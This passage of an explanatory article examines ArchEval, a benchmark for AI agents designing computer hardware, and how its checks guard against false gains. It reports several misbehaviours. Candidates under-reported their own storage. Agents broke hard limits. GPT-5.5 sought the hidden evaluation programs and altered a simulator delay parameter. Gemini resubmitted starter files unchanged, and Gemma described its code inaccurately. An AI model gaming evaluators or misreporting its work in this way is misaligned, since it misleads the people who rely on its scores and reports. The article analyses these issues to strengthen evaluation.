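Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex coding tool and three other models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B) in a simpler framework. At L1, three of the four agents averaged about 1.7 times the baseline's performance, and Flash-Lite matched the baseline. At L3, only GPT-5.5 stayed above the baseline, at 1.21 times its performance.

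At L3 the agents also had to predict how their designs would perform, and the predictions were poor. In a task where processors exchange data, Flash-Lite predicted that its design would take 25,800 cycles and the baseline 26,000. The simulator measured 218,500 cycles for the design and 5,240 for the baseline, a 42-fold slowdown instead of the predicted 1% gain. ArchEval records such predictions but takes official scores only from its own simulator runs.

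### From a submitted file to a score

A submission to the cache-replacement challenge goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a policy in two C++ files and submits them.
2. ArchEval checks the format and any limits it can verify from the code. Here, the policy may store at most 256 bytes of its own records and contain at most 1,000 lines.
3. It compiles the policy into ChampSim, the simulator used in the ArchAgent study.
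4. An isolated container simulates six recorded programs, each with 3 million warm-up instructions followed by 7 million measured ones.
5. ArchEval checks any limits that depend on the simulator's output, such as the minimum accuracy in another challenge.
6. It divides the policy's instructions per cycle (IPC) by those of LRU, the baseline.

For measures where lower is better, such as running time, ArchEval divides the baseline's result by the candidate's, so a score above 1 always means the candidate beat the baseline. ArchEval runs the baseline through the same evaluation script as the candidate, with the same workload and hardware settings.

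Each attempt also returns a typed outcome, a label that records how far it got:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `VALIDATION_REJECT` | The design has the wrong format or breaks a limit that ArchEval can check before simulation |
| `BUILD_FAIL` | The code does not compile or link |
| `SIM_TIMEOUT` | The simulation exceeds its limit on time or other resources |
| `SIM_OK` | The simulation finished and produced a score |

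These labels show an agent what to repair. They also prevent a failed run from being mistaken for a measurement, as happened with the database crash that looked like a saving in processing time.

### Why invalid designs count as losses

ArchEval summarises an agent's results by the geometric mean of its valid scores and by its win rate, which is the share of all 20 challenges in which the agent beat the baseline. An invalid design has no score, so it doesn't affect the mean, but it counts as a loss in the win rate.

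Without the win rate, an agent could look better by failing. Suppose it scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 on three challenges, for a geometric mean of 0.58. If the third design fails to compile, the geometric mean of the other two is 1.41, but the win rate is still one in three.

The difference is smaller in the real results. At L3, Gemma beat the baseline on 7 challenges and had no valid design on 3. Its win rate was 35%, but it would have been 41% if Wang and colleagues had counted only the 17 valid designs. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), which tests agents across several stages of chip design, has a similar safeguard. When one of its deliberately altered test designs fails to build, the evaluator still counts it in the total, so the failure can't raise the score.

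### Two records that differ in one setting

A valid design can still produce a false gain if the baseline ran under different conditions. ArchEval therefore has a separate configuration checker that confirms each run uses the intended simulator image (a packaged copy of the software), workload, baseline, hardware settings, constraints and budget. It also checks which source files the agent may read. Wang and colleagues added it because two runs can look comparable but differ in a small, important detail.

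The two records below are invented. The policies are meant to differ, but the warm-up lengths are not:

| Setting | Baseline run | Candidate run |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator image | build 7f3a | build 7f3a |
| Workload | trace A | trace A |
| Replacement policy | LRU | New policy |
| Last-level cache | 2 MiB, 16 lines per set | 2 MiB, 16 lines per set |
| Processor clock | 4 GHz | 4 GHz |
| Warm-up instructions | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
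| Measured instructions | 7,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Time limit | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Someone left a zero out of the baseline's warm-up length. A simulated cache starts empty, so a program's first requests all have to go to memory. As *Memory Access Characterization of Large Language Models in CPU Environment* (2025) explains, researchers use a warm-up, simulating some instructions without recording them, so that these unavoidable misses don't affect the result.

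Suppose the new policy is exactly as good as LRU, and the cache's 32,768 lines fill evenly over the first 3 million instructions. After 300,000 instructions, about 29,500 lines are still empty. If filling each one adds 50 cycles, the LRU baseline's measured time includes an extra 1.47 million cycles. The new policy takes 17.5 million cycles (an IPC of 0.400) and the baseline takes 18.97 million (0.369). The new policy therefore appears 8.4% faster, which is many times Policy31's lead over Mockingjay.

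A checker finds such a mismatch only if it compares the right setting. ChampSim's configuration file alone covers the processor's clock, caches, queues and many delays, according to *The Championship Simulator* (2022). ArchEval's published list of checked items doesn't name the warm-up length, although the workload settings may include it. *Beyond Static Policies* (2026) compared eight combinations of cache policies and prefetchers using the same warm-up and measurement settings, processor, memory model and simulator code.

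Software versions can differ too. ArchSim (2026), a service for running hardware simulations, records the version of each simulator component and uses the same versions throughout an experiment. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of an online book on AI-assisted hardware design, recommends identifying scripts, workloads and containers by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Editing a file changes its hash, even if its name stays the same.

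ArchEval's paper and website both describe a challenge called `cache_replacement`, but the tests differ, so the name alone doesn't identify the configuration. The paper's version has a 256-byte storage limit and uses six programs from the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark. The website's version allows 4 KB and uses one program from the older SPEC CPU2006, with 500 million measured instructions. LRU's IPC is 0.375 in the paper and 0.697 on the website, so a new policy with an IPC of 0.6 would be a large improvement over LRU in the paper's version but worse than LRU in the website's.

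### Counting storage in the source code

In ArchAgent v2, each candidate reported its own storage, so it could pass the check by leaving out a table. ArchEval's static storage checker instead reads the submitted code and adds up the bits in its declared fields. The checker also rejects code that requests more memory while running, because the total would not include that memory.

The paper's cache has 2,048 sets of 16 lines each. When a set is full, the policy chooses which of its lines to discard. The 256-byte limit allows 2,048 bits, or one bit per set. Flash-Lite did this calculation correctly and declared an array of 256 one-byte values. The checker counted 2,048 bits and accepted the design, which ran about 6% slower than LRU.

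Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can follow an exact limit but struggle to choose a good design within it. But the comparison with LRU is unequal, because LRU has to remember the order in which the program last used the lines in each set. Storing each line's place in that order takes 4 bits, or 16 KiB in total, which is 64 times the limit. The website warns that the LRU example may exceed the storage limit. All four agents scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on this challenge at L3, but those scores don't show how good their policies were for 256 bytes. A second baseline that fits within the limit would help show this.

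The storage checker doesn't measure the circuits that use the stored bits. GPT-5.5's L3 policy hashed several memory addresses together to choose which line to discard. That hashing could need extra circuitry or time on a real chip without adding to the storage total. The policy lost to LRU, but the same omission could help a faster design.

Under the website's rules, a failed storage check or build doesn't use up one of the agent's five submissions, so an agent can correct its arithmetic without losing a chance to test the design. But an agent looking for a gap in the checker can also retry without limit.

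### The area limit and an 18-fold gain

One challenge is to design a compute-in-memory chip, which does arithmetic inside grids of memory cells called crossbars. The score is based on energy multiplied by running time, which the MNSIM simulator calculates. At L1, GPT-5.5 improved this figure by making the crossbars larger, but ArchEval rejected the designs because they exceeded the area limit. The best legal design only matched the baseline.

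At L2, the same agent wrote a program to test many configurations and found a legal design that scored 18.75. The design had a different arrangement of processing elements and more parallel converters, the circuits that turn a crossbar's electrical output into numbers. The converters were 4-bit. Using fewer bits generally saves energy but rounds the results more coarsely, which can make a neural network less accurate.

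The specification for this challenge limits area and code length but sets no minimum accuracy, whereas a related challenge on the same simulator requires 73.8% accuracy on an image-classification test. Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the 18.75 design, so part of the gain may come from giving up accuracy that a user needs. This one result also raises GPT-5.5's L2 average to 1.88, above its L1 average of 1.74. If the design had only matched the baseline, the L2 average would have been about 1.6.

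### How often the agents respected the limits

The first three columns of figures below give the share of submissions that respected the hard limits. The last column is a count of the scores that the paper lists for individual L3 challenges:

| Agent | L1 | L2 | L3 | L3 challenges with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 80% | 90% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 83% | 85% | 18 of 20 |
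| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 72% | 63% | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | 59% | 47% | 17 of 20 |

Stronger models did not always follow the limits more closely. At L1, GPT-5.5 broke them in a quarter of its submissions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in a tenth.

The L3 figures are inconsistent. Only 47% of Flash-Lite's submissions stayed within the limits, yet it received a score on 85% of the challenges. The paper also reports that 56 of the 80 L3 designs ran successfully and met the hard constraints, but it lists scores for 72. Every L3 challenge allows only one attempt, so retries can't explain the gap. The review of the limits may have included formatting rules that don't block a score, or it may have mislabelled some designs. If neither is the cause, ArchEval gave scores to some illegal designs.

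### Is endpoint delay a design choice?

In another challenge, eight processors each start with a set of numbers and must all end up with the totals, an operation called AllReduce. The processors form a ring, so each is directly connected to only two others. The agent chooses how they exchange data, and a simulator called ASTRA-sim calculates the time. GPT-5.5 tried six designs at L1:

| Design | Endpoint delay | Cycles |
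|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange (the starting design) | Not reported | 15,775 |
| Halving-doubling, which takes fewer steps | 0 | Simulation failed |
| Halving-doubling | 1 ns | 64,772 |
| Direct exchange | 1 ns | 15,748 |
| Direct exchange, data split into 4 parts, 2 active at once | 1 ns | 12,376 |
| Direct exchange, data split into 8 parts, 4 active at once | 1 ns | 10,188 |

The final design took 35.4% fewer cycles than the first. Along the way, the agent also changed the endpoint delay, which the ASTRA-sim documentation page *Argument ${SYSTEM_CONFIG}* defines as the time a processor spends handling a message after receiving it.

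Treating the delay as a design choice is reasonable. ASTRA-sim puts it in the same file as the communication algorithm. *System Layer* (Won, 2024) explains that this part of the simulator imitates communication libraries, which are software. Better software might handle messages sooner. ArchGym's *AstraSim Simulator Documentation* lists the delay among the parameters a search may vary, with a range of 1 to 1,000 and a default of 1.

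But the delay also depends on the processor, and lowering a number in a configuration file doesn't make a real processor respond in a nanosecond. Under the challenge specification, the agent chooses an algorithm and its parameters "on fixed hardware". The specification fixes the number of processors and the network's layout but doesn't mention endpoint delay. If the delay represents a hardware property, 1 ns may be an illegal setting. Wang and colleagues present the run as an example of effective exploration and don't call the change an exploit.

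The agent chose 1 ns mainly to avoid a simulator error rather than for hardware reasons. It first tried zero, which no rule in the challenge rejected, but an assertion inside the simulator stopped the run. The agent guessed that zero delay had made several events happen at the same moment, so it used the smallest positive delay instead.

The delay had little effect on this result. With direct exchange, changing it to 1 ns saved 27 cycles, or 0.2%. Splitting the data into eight parts could make the delay matter more, because the processors handle more messages. Even if the change saved eight times as much, restoring the original delay would raise the final time only to about 10,400 cycles, still a 34% improvement. In a workload with thousands of tiny messages, the delay could account for much more of the gain. The evaluator could prevent this by fixing the delay, or by setting a realistic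 minimum and giving the baseline the same value.

### What isolation does not stop

ArchEval runs its official simulator outside the agent's workspace. An agent can't edit the simulator, workload, baseline or scoring code, and it can't submit a result from its own copy. At L2, Flash-Lite couldn't get a branch-predictor simulation to finish, so it wrote a table of results that it labelled as estimates. The table didn't affect its score.

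Isolation also hides information that an agent might exploit. GPT-5.5 looked for the exact programs that the L2 evaluator would use on the same challenge. It didn't find them, so it aimed for a predictor that worked well on a broader set.

Wang and colleagues list four problems that isolation doesn't prevent. The first is overfitting to feedback. At L1, an agent can measure up to ten cache policies on the same six programs that determine its score, and ArchEval has no held-out evaluation for the winner. ArchEval also measures only 7 million instructions of each program, which keeps the evaluation fast but, as in the ArchAgent search, may reward gains that don't last in longer runs.

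The score may also not match the real goal, as with the 4-bit converters if the user cares about accuracy. Separate processes can't supply a missing requirement. They also can't correct an error in the simulator's own model, so a policy like Policy12 that loses memory writes could pass every setting and storage check.

Agents can also submit the starter files unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in two of the six L3 challenges that required source code. Its scores were 0.68 and 0.92, so copying didn't produce a false gain. But if a starter file were better than the baseline, an agent could win without designing anything.

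Finally, the code may not match its description. Gemma described one branch predictor as having a single table of past branches, but the submitted code used three tables and chose between two prediction methods. The measured performance can still be genuine, but a reader would credit it to the wrong design. ArchEval stores the agent's files, actions and results so that reviewers can find such mismatches afterwards.

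### The evidence for the checks

A file comparison can identify a copied starter, but many other checks need judgement. Wang and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B to assess whether designs were original and whether they followed the agent's analysis of the workload. Gemma was also one of the four tested agents, so it assessed its own work as well as that of the other three agents. The researchers say these labels need further calibration.

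Each agent ran only once per challenge and level, so a second run could easily reverse the order of Gemma's L1 average (1.75) and GPT-5.5's (1.74). Gemma also used about 0.31 million tokens per L1 run, while GPT-5.5 used about 3.93 million. The configuration checker keeps the hardware test the same for both, but it doesn't equalise the computation they use.

No experiment removes one check at a time to measure how many false gains it prevents. The oversized crossbars show that the area limit changed at least one result, but the paper doesn't report how well they scored before ArchEval rejected them. The researchers could rescore the stored submissions with one check switched off at a time and count how many illegal designs would have won. That count would probably be too low, because the agents knew about many of the limits when they wrote those designs. A stronger test would also run new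 searches without each check, some with agents told to attack the evaluator, as in the work on GPU kernels.
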